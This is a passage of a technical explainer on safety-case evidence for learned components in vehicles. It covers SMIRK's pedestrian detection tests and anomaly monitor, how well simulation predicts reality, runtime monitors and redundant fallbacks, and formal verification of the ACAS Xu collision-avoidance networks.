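A rough calculation suggests that the short distance isn't the whole explanation. If the car had slowed at 7 m/s² from the start of the first run, and the pedestrian had kept running at 3 m/s, they would have met after time $t$, where

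$$20 = (16 + 3)\,t - \tfrac{1}{2} \times 7\,t^2$$

This gives $t \approx 1.4$ seconds and an impact at about 6 m/s. In the second run, the car would have needed less than 9 metres to stop. Something evidently delayed the braking in both runs. The radar may have reported the pedestrian late. The tests would not show this because they measure SMIRK's delay from the radar's first report. The simulated brakes may also have needed time to build up force.

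The tests therefore support the claim that the car starts to brake when the radar reports a pedestrian on a collision course. The top-level claim that the system is acceptably safe needs evidence about what happens after braking starts. A better criterion would require the car to avoid every collision that prompt full braking could avoid, and to keep the impact speed close to the lowest achievable in the rest. On the figures above, SMIRK would fail this criterion in both runs.

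### Thirteen encounters without ghost braking

Another 13 scenarios put a sphere, cube, cone or pyramid on a collision course. SMIRK never braked. If these scenarios were independent random draws from all the encounters in which the car should not brake, the 95% upper bound $p$ on the probability of ghost braking would satisfy

$$(1-p)^{13} = 0.05$$

which gives $p \approx 0.21$. So even under this generous assumption, the car might brake wrongly in one such encounter in five.

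Borg and colleagues did not draw the scenarios at random but selected them from 324 combinations to spread the tests across the classes, without regard to how often each occurs. The published list omits two of the classes they had defined, stationary objects and objects that start on the road. A stationary object in the lane is perhaps the most obvious cause of ghost braking. Cars also don't meet sliding pyramids on real roads, so no calculation on these 13 results can give a rate for real roads.

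Borg and colleagues repeated the scenarios with random changes of up to 10% in the numerical settings, and SMIRK passed again. The repeats show that the results don't depend on exact values, but they provide little evidence about other objects because the shapes stayed the same. The runs also tested the system with its anomaly detector, so they don't compensate for the pedestrian detector's own weakness with cubes and pyramids.

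### Do better detection scores mean fewer collisions?

SMIRK's collisions happened even though its detector worked perfectly. A car can also avoid a collision despite many detection errors. Developers who choose between detectors by their test scores need to know how well those scores predict collisions.

*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports how closely several scores tracked the collision rate when different detectors controlled a simulated car. The first score below is mean average precision, introduced in the previous section. The second, from the nuScenes benchmark, also includes errors in properties such as position and size. The third adds the paper's own safety measure.

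| Score | Correlation with collision rate | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Mean average precision | 0.70 | 49% |
| nuScenes detection score | 0.81 | 65% |
| nuScenes score with safety measure | 0.93 | 86% |

The most common score explains only half of the variation in collisions, partly because boxes with the same overlap can differ in how dangerous they are. Suppose the rear of a truck is 20 metres ahead, and one detector places it at 18 metres and another at 22. The overlap can be identical, but the second error is more dangerous because the car has two metres less room than the detector indicates. Liao and colleagues' measure gives higher scores to boxes that cover the whole object as seen from the car and are no farther away than the object.

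The 0.93 correlation calls for some caution, because Liao and colleagues designed the winning score themselves and the collisions were simulated. A high correlation also only helps to rank detectors, not to estimate how often a car with the best one will crash. The distance error matters less for SMIRK, because the radar measures the distance and the camera only has to confirm that the object is a person.

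Some metrics try to weight errors by their consequences. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes scoring each error by the effort the car would need to avoid a collision. This helps with stored images, where the car cannot react, so testers cannot see which errors it would have recovered from. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) accounts for detection time, but explicitly does not treat a good score as a guarantee that the whole system is safe. Such scores can replace the 93% in a requirement, but the safety case still needs a separate goal for the car's behaviour.

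### From eight simulated figures to real people

SMIRK runs only in a simulator, so its developers don't need to show that simulated tests predict real ones. The developers of a real car would. Part of their argument might look like this:

- V1, goal: On real roads within the ODD, the detector misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres.
  - supported by VS1, strategy: Argue from simulated tests and their agreement with real tests
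    - supported by V2, goal: The detector misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres in simulation.
      - supported by VSn1, solution: Verification results
    - supported by V3, goal: The simulated people and surroundings represent those in the ODD.
    - supported by V4, goal: The detector's errors in simulation agree with its errors in matching real scenes.
      - supported by VSn2, solution: Results of paired tests

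SMIRK's results would support V2 but not V3. The 208,884 verification images show only three of the simulator's eight human figures, and Borg and colleagues note that the scenes hardly vary apart from moving clouds. The images therefore show how well the detector finds these three figures in many positions. Despite their number, they provide very little evidence of how well it would detect a different figure.

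Suppose the three figures were a random sample of pedestrians and the detector recognised all of them. The 95% upper bound on the share of pedestrians whose appearance it cannot recognise would be

$$1 - 0.05^{1/3} \approx 63\%$$

Even with all eight pedestrian figures, the bound would still be 31%, and the developers trained the detector on three of them. The radar tests cover even less variation because every simulated pedestrian has the same radar signature, so they cannot show whether the radar would detect a small child as early as a tall man.

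Recent experiments with other detectors suggest how much performance can drop on real images after training on simulated ones. In *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026), two camera-based detectors trained only on images from a simulator achieved about 61% of the score they reached with real training data. Adding images of scenes reconstructed from real recordings raised this to 89% for one and 93% for the other. In *How Real is CARLAs Dynamic Vision Sensor?* (2025), detectors for event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of whole images, also did poorly on real data when trained only on simulated data. Their scores rose almost linearly with the share of real data in training.

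Ordinary differences between synthetic and real data can change a detector's test results. *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* (2026) compares real roadside laser scans with scans from digital twins, which are virtual copies of the same sites. The twins had no walking pedestrians. Their scans contained about 220,000 points, compared with 50,000 in the real test scans, and their bounding boxes were tighter than the ones people had drawn on the real data. The difference in boxes alone can turn a true positive into a false positive. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) also lists lighting, texture, occlusion and unfamiliar background objects among the differences.

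None of these experiments used SMIRK's network, so their percentages don't apply to it. But SMIRK's developers would have no grounds to assume a smaller drop, because its detector was trained on much less varied data than most.

### The same test in simulation and in reality

Evidence for V4 has to come from running the same encounter in simulation and in the real world. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) did this in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, using a small model car on indoor tracks with fixed obstacles. They built a digital twin of the car and the rooms, and compared fully simulated runs with real ones. They also tried mixed reality, in which a real car drives while software inserts virtual objects into its sensor data.

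The car had two alternative driving systems. One used separate modules and found obstacles by grouping laser-measured points, without machine learning. The other was a single neural network that steered directly from camera images. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left the track:

| System and course | Real failures | Simulated failures | Mixed-reality failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modules, harder course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
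| Modules given the true obstacle positions, harder course | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | Not tested |
| Single network, harder course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Single network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Errors in perception caused the real failures in the first row. These failures disappeared in the second row, when the researchers bypassed the sensors and gave the planning module the true positions of the obstacles. The errors did not appear in simulation because the simulated sensor data were too clean. This is the dangerous kind of disagreement for a safety case, because the system never failed in simulation but failed in half of the real tests.

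The single network's results show that the same simulator can be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic. The tests had few runs and no pedestrians, so the rates provide little evidence about full-size cars. The direct comparison is still more informative than judging how realistic the simulated images look.

Few studies of the gap between simulation and reality report safety outcomes. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 such studies. Of these, 107 compared sensor data or perception, for instance by image similarity or detection scores. Only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions, and eight reported pass/fail results or how often a system had to give up control. Twelve studies examined the realism of pedestrians and other vulnerable road users.

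The reviewers call for paired tests that report all four combinations of passing and failing in simulation and in reality. A developer could then estimate the probability that a car fails in reality given that it passed in simulation, which V4 requires. The reviewers also want results near the pass mark reported separately, since a small timing error matters most when the car only just stops.

Paired tests can also reduce the number of real tests. *Sim2Val* (2025) describes a method that corrects the average of a few real tests with the help of many simulated ones. In its standard form, the estimate is

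$$\hat{\mu} = \bar{y}_n - \beta\,(\bar{x}_n - \bar{x}_N)$$

Here $\bar{y}_n$ is the average result of $n$ real tests, $\bar{x}_n$ is the average of the same $n$ tests in simulation, and $\bar{x}_N$ is the average of a much larger number of simulated tests. The formula corrects for the chance that the $n$ tests were harder than usual in simulation. The simulator can be wrong on average without biasing the estimate, because the formula uses only differences between simulated results.

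The number of real tests saved depends on the correlation $\rho$ between paired results. With the best choice of $\beta$ and a very large $N$, the variance is multiplied by $1 - \rho^2$. At a correlation of 0.9, 19 real tests are as informative as 100 would be without simulation, while at 0.5 it takes 75. On the model car's harder course, the modular system never failed in simulation, so the simulated results did not vary. The correction would have been zero, and the developers would have needed as many real tests as without simulation.

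## Runtime monitors and independent fallbacks

A pedestrian detector may encounter someone who looks unlike anyone in the test images, no matter how many tests it has passed. Developers can prepare for this by adding a runtime monitor, a separate mechanism that checks the learned component while the vehicle is operating and can reject or override its output. They can then argue in the safety case that a simpler mechanism will intervene before a wrong output hurts anyone, rather than that the network is nearly always right. Engineers have long experience of supporting such claims for switches, relays and short conventional programs.

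The safety argument for a runtime monitor has four premises: the monitor detects when the learned component fails, it detects the failure early enough, the cause of the failure doesn't also disable the monitor, and the vehicle's response is itself safe. SMIRK's anomaly detector and a proposed robot for nuclear sites show how each premise can be false.

### Where the check sits

An input monitor examines what the learned component receives and might reject an image because of heavy fog. An output check examines what the component produces and might reject a planned path that would take a delivery robot through a wall. A fallback channel has its own sensor and its own way to stop the vehicle, so it works even if the learned component produces nothing.

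Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) included a template for monitors in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, which they wrote for Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory. It has an environmental guard, a health guard and a behaviour guard, followed by recovery actions. They used Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), a notation similar to GSN. In GSN, the three places for a check lead to differently shaped arguments:

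- R1, goal: The vehicle stays safe when its learned component is wrong.
  - supported by RS1, strategy: Argument from an input monitor
    - supported by R2, goal: The component is wrong acceptably rarely on inputs that the monitor accepts.
    - supported by R3, goal: When the monitor rejects an input, the vehicle does something safe without the component.
  - supported by RS2, strategy: Argument from an output check
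    - supported by R4, goal: Every output that the check accepts is safe to carry out.
    - supported by R5, goal: When the check rejects an output, the vehicle carries out a safe alternative in time.
  - supported by RS3, strategy: Argument from a fallback channel
    - supported by R6, goal: The fallback detects the danger in time with its own sensor.
    - supported by R7, goal: Neither the component nor a shared fault can disable the fallback.
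    - supported by R8, goal: The fallback's reaction is safe.

The input monitor's branch still contains a claim about the network (R2). The monitor reduces the range of images on which the network must perform well, but the developers still need all the test evidence for the remaining images.

The output check's branch has no such claim, but R4 is only realistic if a simple program can tell a safe output from a dangerous one. Such a program can check a planned path against a map or a radar reading, but it cannot confirm that an image contains a pedestrian, because a program that could would already be a pedestrian detector. SMIRK's hand-written rules can reject a detected pedestrian who appears to be flying, but not a traffic cone on the ground that has been mistaken for a pedestrian.

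Guards can also miss a hazardous failure even when each one works correctly. On a clear day, the input monitor might not flag a life-size poster of a person as unusual, the computer would have no fault, and braking for a pedestrian would look like normal behaviour. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore use a side claim, which in CAE justifies a step in the argument, to justify how the guards are combined. In GSN, this could be another goal, stating that the guards together cover every hazardous failure of the component.

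### How SMIRK rejects unfamiliar images

SMIRK's anomaly detector, the autoencoder described in the first section, is an input monitor, although it runs only after the pedestrian detector has found someone. It squeezes a picture into 1,024 numbers, about a thirtieth of the original amount, and then tries to rebuild it. Borg and colleagues trained it on the same development images as the pedestrian detector. If $x_i$ are the $n$ pixel values of the picture and $\hat{x}_i$ those of the rebuilt version, the reconstruction error is

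$$e = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2$$

SMIRK rejects the object if $e$ exceeds 0.004. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this threshold corresponds to a typical error of about 6% of the brightness range.

Borg and colleagues looked for a threshold that would reject about as many validation samples as there were outliers. The outliers were cylinders and the other samples each showed one of three human figures, so the threshold reflects how well the autoencoder reconstructs those three figures.

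Running the monitor on the whole image worked well for large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog, but a cube in the road changed the error too little to stand out from the background. SMIRK now cuts out the detected object and stretches it to the average proportions of a pedestrian. This makes the monitor better at rejecting cubes, but its input leaves out the sky and most of the road. A car that also had to recognise when it was leaving its ODD would need a second monitor for the whole scene.

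The autoencoder couldn't reliably tell cylinders from people at close range, probably because few training images showed people that close. Borg and colleagues switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away, so within that distance SMIRK has only its hand-written rules to protect against unfamiliar objects.

### What the anomaly detector gains and costs

The verification results show both sides of the trade:

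| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives within 80 m | – | 330 | 23 |
| False positives per image within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Images with a missed pedestrian within 80 m | – | 210 | 2,972 |
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

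The anomaly detector rejected every cube and pyramid, which brought false positives within the limit. The 23 remaining false positives were mostly detections of distant children with poorly fitting bounding boxes. But the detector also caused SMIRK to miss people in 2,762 more images, nine for every false positive it removed.

The mismatch between the written and tested limits affects the result in the last row. The detector alone meets both limits, but SMIRK with the anomaly detector passes at 3% and would fail at 1%. The safety case must establish which limit applies before it can claim that the requirement holds.

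All the additional misses are within 50 metres, and because the autoencoder is off at very short range, they lie between 10 and 50 metres. They are also very unevenly distributed among the three human figures in the verification data:

| Figure | Misses by the detector alone, all distances | Misses with the anomaly detector, all distances |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 74 | 87 |
| Boy | 4,126 | 4,329 |
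| Man | 54 | 2,600 |

The man appears to be the road worker, because the verification set contains no other adult male. The set has about 29,000 images of each figure within 50 metres, and nearly all of the 2,600 misses are in this range. SMIRK therefore misses the road worker in about 9% of these images, which is above the 7% limit. The average across the three figures is only 3.2% because SMIRK rarely misses the other two at this distance.

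Borg and colleagues examined the children separately as the most troublesome group, and showed that SMIRK still met its limits for them. But within 50 metres, SMIRK missed the boy in only 249 images, a tenth as many as for the road worker.

The internal test data did not reveal this problem. On that data, the anomaly detector added only 20 misses within 80 metres, for a woman in casual clothes and a man in business casual. These two pedestrians presumably looked more like those in the training data than the road worker did. This is a good reason to verify with people absent from both networks' training data and to report the results for each person separately.

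In a sense, the autoencoder worked as intended, because it can only measure how closely an object resembles the training data. SMIRK is required both to reject unfamiliar input and to identify pedestrians regardless of appearance. These requirements conflict whenever a real person looks unusual, and a monitor of this kind then rejects the person as unfamiliar input. On a real road, this might affect people in costumes, under umbrellas or carrying large boxes.

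AI Sweden's web page about the images, *SMIRK and MoreSMIRK datasets*, calls the GSN argument and its 34 documents "proof" that SMIRK's learned component achieved its safety goals. The road worker is a reason to doubt that the component achieved them, even in the simulator.

### One rejection is final

Missing an object in a single image matters less if the car gets many chances to detect it, but SMIRK loses most of those chances because it permanently ignores any object that the anomaly detector has rejected once. Borg and colleagues justify this rule on the grounds that only one object appears at a time in the operational design domain.

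At 36 km/h, a car with SMIRK first examines a stationary person when he is 40 metres away. It needs only about 7 metres to stop, so it has more than 30 images in which to recognise him. But if the anomaly detector rejects the first image in which the pedestrian detector finds him, the other images no longer count. If that image is typical of those within 50 metres, the car will fail to brake for the road worker in about 9% of encounters. If SMIRK could change its mind and rejections were independent, three images would be enough to reduce this to

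$$0.09^3 \approx 0.07\%$$

Above about 45 km/h, the system usually first examines a stationary person from more than 50 metres away, and the autoencoder rejected nobody at that distance. So this weakness mainly affects slower cars and people who enter the car's path late.

The system tests could easily have missed it. Four of the 25 scenarios with pedestrians used the road worker, and Borg and colleagues repeated each once with small random changes, for a total of eight runs. If each run had a 9% chance of rejection, all eight would succeed about 47% of the time.

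The rule does protect against ghost braking. If the anomaly detector wrongly accepted a pyramid in 1% of images, and the car braked after a single acceptance, then 27 independent images would give a 24% chance of braking. A compromise would be to require, say, three acceptances in five images. Developers have to test whichever rule they choose on whole encounters, because the miss rate per image doesn't include the rule's effect.

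### A robot in a nuclear storage pond

SMIRK's monitor can only prevent braking. The argument is much easier in the nuclear robot's safety case, because the second channel there can only add a reason to stop or turn away.

Anderson and Dennis (2023), in *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments*, describe a hypothetical robot that surveys a pond of spent reactor fuel. They mainly examine a collision with the pond or its contents. They put the resulting radiation dose at under 2 millisieverts, roughly what a person in Britain receives from natural sources in a year. The robot navigates with the help of a neural network that classifies images. They consider it infeasible at present to place a safety claim on such a network, and they propose two ways to avoid needing that claim.

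The simpler design surrounds the robot with "cat's whiskers". When a whisker touches something, it presses a microswitch, which opens a relay and cuts the power to the propellers. Engineers can analyse every part of this chain and estimate how often it fails. But the robot can only stop, even where it could have steered around the obstacle. Anderson and Dennis are reasonably certain that a safety case could use this design now.

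The other design adds a conventional collision sensor, such as an ultrasonic sensor or a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The robot acts if either this sensor or the image classifier reports an obstacle (a one-out-of-two vote). A separate controller then applies explicit rules to decide whether to turn or reverse. Engineers can verify these rules by model checking, in which a program searches the states the controller can reach for violations of a requirement. A timer can trigger the complete stop if the manoeuvre takes too long. Anderson and Dennis expect this design to become feasible only in the medium term, because the existing verification tools are academic software and not ready for a nuclear site.

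In the second design, the safety claim depends only on the collision sensor and the controller, though the classifier may help.

### What a vote can and cannot do

Suppose, for illustration, that the classifier misses 5% of obstacles and the sensor 0.1%, and that they raise false alarms in 2% and 0.5% of cases without an obstacle. If their errors are independent, the voting rule makes a large difference:

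| Rule | Missed obstacles | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| The robot reacts if either channel reports an obstacle | 0.005% | 2.5% |
| The robot reacts only if both report it | 5.1% | 0.01% |

SMIRK follows the second rule, because the pedestrian detector has to find a person and the anomaly detector has to accept the result. It had fewer false positives and more misses, consistent with the table. The first rule suits the pond, where an unnecessary stop usually wastes only time. On a road, an unnecessary emergency stop can kill someone, so a car should not brake whenever any channel raises an alarm.

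The figure of 0.005%, or one miss in 20,000, also depends on independence. A cloud of silt might hide an obstacle from both the camera and a lidar. Let $c$ be the probability of such a shared cause, and let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the probabilities that the channels fail for separate reasons when it is absent. Then the probability that both miss the obstacle is

$$P = c + (1-c)\,q_1 q_2$$

If silt accounts for half of the sensor's failures, $c$ is 0.0005. With the overall miss rates of 5% and 0.1% unchanged, $P$ rises to about 0.000525, or one in 1,900. The robot is then about ten times as likely to miss an obstacle as it would be if the two channels failed independently. An ultrasonic sensor would probably share fewer failures with the camera than a lidar would, because it doesn't rely on light.

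A safety case for the robot doesn't need to estimate $c$ if it makes no claim about the classifier's reliability. The two channels can't both fail more often than the more reliable one fails, so $P$ is at most 0.1% however strongly their errors are correlated. This bound requires only that the classifier cannot suppress the sensor's alarm, and that the controller and propellers respond to it. Both channels share the controller and propellers, so voting doesn't compensate for failures in these components, and the safety case needs separate claims about them.

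SMIRK has no comparable bound for missed pedestrians, because either network can prevent the car from braking. Both networks also receive images from the same camera and were trained on the same three human figures, so both may err on a person who looks unlike those figures.

SMIRK's published argument largely leaves out shared hardware faults. The project's code repository, RISE's *SMIRK*, states the simplifying assumption that the surrounding development process meets ISO 26262, the standard for such faults. For a real car, developers would need to include an argument about these faults before they could claim that a monitor keeps working when the component it checks fails.

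### How often the monitor has to work

Even a component on which the safety case places no trust has to be reasonably good. If it steers the robot towards an obstacle $d$ times a year, and the guard fails on a fraction $q$ of those occasions, the expected number of collisions per year is

$$\lambda = d\,q$$

If a guard fails once in every 1,000 demands, ten demands a year lead to one collision a century on average, and a thousand demands a year lead to one a year.

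Frequent demands can also make the guard less effective. Anderson and Dennis point out that its parts wear out faster, and that operators who often see it trip may start to ignore it or switch it off. They therefore keep a minimal claim that the guard won't have to act too often. For a learned component, this claim could be a limit on dangerous commands per hour, which is much easier to support with tests than a claim that dangerous commands almost never happen. The developers also have to watch the rate in service, because a new layout in the pond could raise it without any change to the robot.

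### Acting in time

A monitor can recognise every failure and still be too late. If the robot is moving at 0.3 m/s when a whisker touches the wall, and the water slows it by 0.1 m/s² once the propellers lose power, it will drift another

$$\frac{0.3^2}{2 \times 0.1} = 0.45 \text{ m}$$

The whiskers must therefore reach more than 45 centimetres ahead, with extra length to allow for the relay's delay. These speeds are invented, but a real safety case needs the same calculation for the robot's highest speed and heaviest load. A contact switch cannot protect pedestrians from a car because a car travelling at 70 km/h needs about 27 metres to stop.

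SMIRK's computing time is a smaller problem. In the system tests, recognition took a median of 22 milliseconds and at most 52, and even in the longest case a car at 70 km/h would travel only about a metre. At ten images a second, a rule that needs three acceptances would add at least 0.2 seconds after the first, during which the car would travel almost 4 metres.

### Is the reaction safe?

When SMIRK's anomaly detector rejects an object, the car continues as if the camera had detected no pedestrian, even though the radar has already reported something on a collision course. Borg and colleagues assume that SMIRK would run alongside other systems in a real car, such as systems that detect large animals or avoid other kinds of collision. Ignoring an unfamiliar object is safe only if one of these systems, or the driver, deals with it. The safety case for the whole car therefore needs a goal for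 objects that SMIRK rejects, perhaps as an away goal from the module of another collision-avoidance system.

A driverless shuttle has nobody to take over, so doing nothing would be much harder to defend. The shuttle could instead treat an unfamiliar object as an obstacle and slow down gently while it collects more images. This is less dangerous than full braking when another vehicle is following, but it leaves less distance to stop if the object is a pedestrian. SMIRK's first release doesn't have this option because it always brakes at full power.

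Stopping in the pond is not entirely safe either. Anderson and Dennis list a separate hazard in which the robot fails completely and nobody can retrieve it. The collision guard could cause this hazard if a faulty whisker switch kept cutting the power in the middle of the pond. The designers would need a way to recover the robot without its propellers, such as a tether.

An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so its fallback has to give advice itself. A conventional lookup table can therefore be a better fallback for a neural network than a switch that turns the network off.

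## Proof and exhaustive checking in aircraft collision avoidance

ACAS Xu has a lookup table to fall back on, and the table also serves as a specification for the networks that compress it. Pagetti (2022), in *DEEL AI Certification workgroup*, describes this as the simplest case for certifying machine learning. Because they have this specification, engineers can prove properties of these networks that they could only test on sample inputs for a pedestrian detector.

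### How the table gets its scores

ACAS Xa, another member of the ACAS X family, tells the pilots of large aircraft to climb or descend. It is expected to replace TCAS II, the system in today's airliners. Parts of both ACAS Xa and ACAS Xu were not public when *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) presented two simplified open-source versions, VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS. Much of the research below uses these versions.

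The designers compute the scores by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end of an encounter. They start with all scores at zero and repeatedly apply the update

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here $R(s,a)$ is the immediate reward for giving advisory $a$ in state $s$, $T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that state $s'$ follows, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes the scores converge. The rewards are mostly penalties for near mid-air collisions (NMACs), alerts, and reversals of earlier advisories. HorizontalCAS has 21.8 million states, and a computer solves it in a few minutes.

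Suppose an NMAC scores −1,000, a turn scores −10, and future scores are not discounted. With one second left, flying straight leads to an NMAC half the time, for a score of −500. Turning leads to an NMAC 10% of the time, for a score of −10 − 100 = −110, so the best score is −110. One second earlier, flying straight leads to this state 25% of the time and to safety otherwise, for a score of −27.5. Turning leads to it 5% of the time, for a score of −10 − 5.5 = −15.5, so the table's advisory is to turn.

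If the penalty for a turn were 30 points, turning would score −36.5 and flying straight −32.5, so the table would advise waiting. The advice therefore depends partly on how much the designers want to avoid unnecessary turns.

### From two gigabytes to 45 networks

The raw output of this calculation for the real system takes hundreds of gigabytes. The designers thinned the horizontal table by a factor of about 180, but it still exceeds 2 GB. Recent flight management computers have 512 MB of memory, according to the German Aerospace Center study *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026).

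The 45 networks need less than 3 MB. Each network covers one of the five previous advisories and one of the nine intervals of time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Splitting the problem this way makes each network faster to run and easier to analyse.

A complete specification is not enough, because training does not guarantee that the network meets it (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020, *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*).

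### Proving ten properties with Reluplex

Each hidden neuron in these networks is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. As long as no neuron switches between "on" (positive output) and "off" (zero output), the network is a linear formula, which is easy to analyse. But 300 neurons have $2^{300}$, or about $10^{90}$, possible on/off patterns, so no computer can check them one by one.

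*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented an algorithm that avoids checking most of these patterns. It extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities. The user states a property, and the algorithm searches for an input that violates it. If no such input exists, the property holds for every input in the stated range, including those between the points of the table.

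A network with two neurons shows the idea. Let $x$ lie between −1 and 1, and let the output be

$$y = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$$

The property to prove is that $y$ never exceeds 1. Each neuron outputs at most 1, so adding the limits gives $y \le 2$, which is too loose to prove it. Reluplex then splits the problem into two cases. If the first neuron is on, $x$ is at least 0, the second neuron outputs 0, and $y = x \le 1$. If the first neuron is off, $x$ is at most 0 and $y = -x \le 1$, so the property holds in both cases. Reluplex splits a neuron only when it has to, and on the ACAS Xu networks it often had to split only about 10% of the neurons before the rest were settled.

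Katz and colleagues tested ten properties:

| Property | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. If the intruder is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" scores better than a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out for 4 |
| 2. In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
| 3 and 4. If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 each | Proved |
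| 5, 6, 9 and 10. The advice is consistent in a particular region | 1 each | Proved |
| 7. With large vertical separation, the network never advises a strong turn | 1 | Timed out |
| 8. With large vertical separation after "weak left", the network advises "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False |

The two false properties failed for different reasons. The counterexample to property 8 was a real mismatch between the network and the table, which simulations had also found, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Property 2 was a bad requirement. The networks tend to repeat the previous advisory even when the intruder is far away, and the developers decided that this was acceptable. A proof tool can expose mistakes in the requirements as well as in the network.

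The proofs also have a technical weakness because Reluplex calculates with rounded numbers. It checks for accumulated rounding errors, but Katz and colleagues do not claim that this rules out a wrong result. An argument that relies on such a proof needs a separate goal for the tool's correctness.

### What a proof about the network supports

Julian and Kochenderfer regard properties like these as sanity checks. A network could always advise a strong right turn when an intruder approaches from the left and still cause a collision by reversing its advice a few seconds later. To rule this out, the argument has to include the motion of the aircraft.

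Kaur, Ivanov and colleagues (2020), in *Assurance Case Patterns for Cyber-Physical Systems with Deep Neural Networks*, provide GSN templates that show how the two parts fit together. Applied to ACAS Xu, one of them looks like this:

- K1, goal: The aircraft avoids NMACs within its operational design domain (ODD).
  - supported by KS1, strategy: Argue from a model of the encounter
    - supported by K2, goal: In the model, the aircraft never has an NMAC.
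      - supported by KS2, strategy: Argue separately about the network and the rest of the system
        - supported by K3, goal: The network has a certain property.
          - supported by KSn1, solution: Proof from a tool such as Reluplex
        - supported by K4, goal: Any controller with this property keeps the modelled aircraft apart.
    - supported by K5, goal: The model represents the real aircraft, pilots and sensors.

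The ten Reluplex results can support K3, but Katz and colleagues give no argument for K4. Without one, the proofs do not support K2, however many properties they cover. Engineers could instead start from the aircraft's motion and work out which properties would be strong enough for K4.

The other template replaces everything below K2 with an analysis of the network and the aircraft together. Kaur and colleagues note that this analysis works for controllers with few inputs, but not for networks that process images, because an image has too many pixel values. For a system such as SMIRK, the tools of the time could only search for failures, and a search that finds none is weaker evidence than a proof.

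### Following every possible encounter

Julian and Kochenderfer analysed the network and the aircraft together with a method called reachability analysis, which has five steps:

1. Divide all possible encounters into small cells, each covering a narrow range of positions, headings or climb rates.
2. Mark every cell in which an encounter can begin.
3. For each marked cell, use a verification tool to find every advisory that the network could give anywhere in it.
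4. For each of these advisories, calculate where the aircraft could be one second later, and mark every cell that overlaps this region.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until an NMAC cell is marked, in which case the proof fails, or the set of marked cells stops changing, in which case no NMAC can ever happen in the model.

Take a vertical cell in which the intruder flies level, 100 to 150 feet above, and the aircraft with the system climbs at 0 to 5 feet per second. Suppose the network can only advise a descent, to which the pilot responds with an acceleration of −12.2 feet per second squared. If $h$ is the intruder's relative altitude, $v$ the climb rate and $a$ the acceleration, then one second later

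$$h' = h - v - \tfrac{1}{2}a$$

which lies between 100 − 5 + 6.1 = 101.1 feet and 150 − 0 + 6.1 = 156.1 feet. The method marks every cell that overlaps this range. Some of the marked states may be impossible in reality, so the method can fail to prove that a safe system is safe, but it cannot wrongly prove that an unsafe one is safe.

The vertical analysis had 653,600 cells and took under six hours of computing time to find the possible advisories. The horizontal one had 74.1 million cells and took 227 hours. The results depended heavily on the assumptions:

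| System | Assumption | Safety proved? |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical | The pilot's acceleration is within 5 ft/s² of the expected value | Yes |
| Vertical | It is within 6 ft/s² | No |
| Vertical | The pilot reacts up to three seconds late | Only after adding a limit on reversals |
| Horizontal | Turns are exactly as advised and the intruder flies straight | Yes, with at least 1,046 ft of separation |
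| Horizontal | Turn rates vary by up to 0.2 degrees per second | Only after retraining on a table with a lower penalty for alerts |
| Horizontal | Both aircraft fly at the same speed | No |
| Horizontal | The measured position is wrong by up to 5% | No |

The method overestimates where the aircraft can go, so a "no" in this table doesn't show that a collision is possible. But Bak and Tran found encounters that ended in a collision with the early ACAS Xu networks. They assumed perfect sensors, instant reactions and an intruder that only flies straight, so avoiding collisions would be harder in real operation.

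The horizontal proof covers only intruders that turn at 0.2 degrees per second or less. The table's designers allowed up to 1 degree per second, and light aircraft routinely turn at 3. Julian and Kochenderfer had to tighten the assumptions because dynamic programming can accept a small probability of collision, while reachability analysis fails if a collision is possible at all. A safety case that used this proof for K2 would therefore have great difficulty supporting K5, the claim that the model represents reality.

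The method also checks positions only once per second. For the horizontal system this turns out not to matter. The aircraft fly at 200 and 185 feet per second, so the distance between them can change by at most 385 feet in a second. If they are at least 1,046 feet apart at both ends of the second, they cannot come closer than

$$1046 - \frac{385}{2} \approx 853 \text{ ft}$$

in between, which is well above the NMAC limit of 500 feet. Faster aircraft might not have this margin. Clavière and colleagues developed a method that covers every instant, and set it up for aircraft flying at 700 and 600 feet per second. Here too, the intruder flies straight.

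### The safety net

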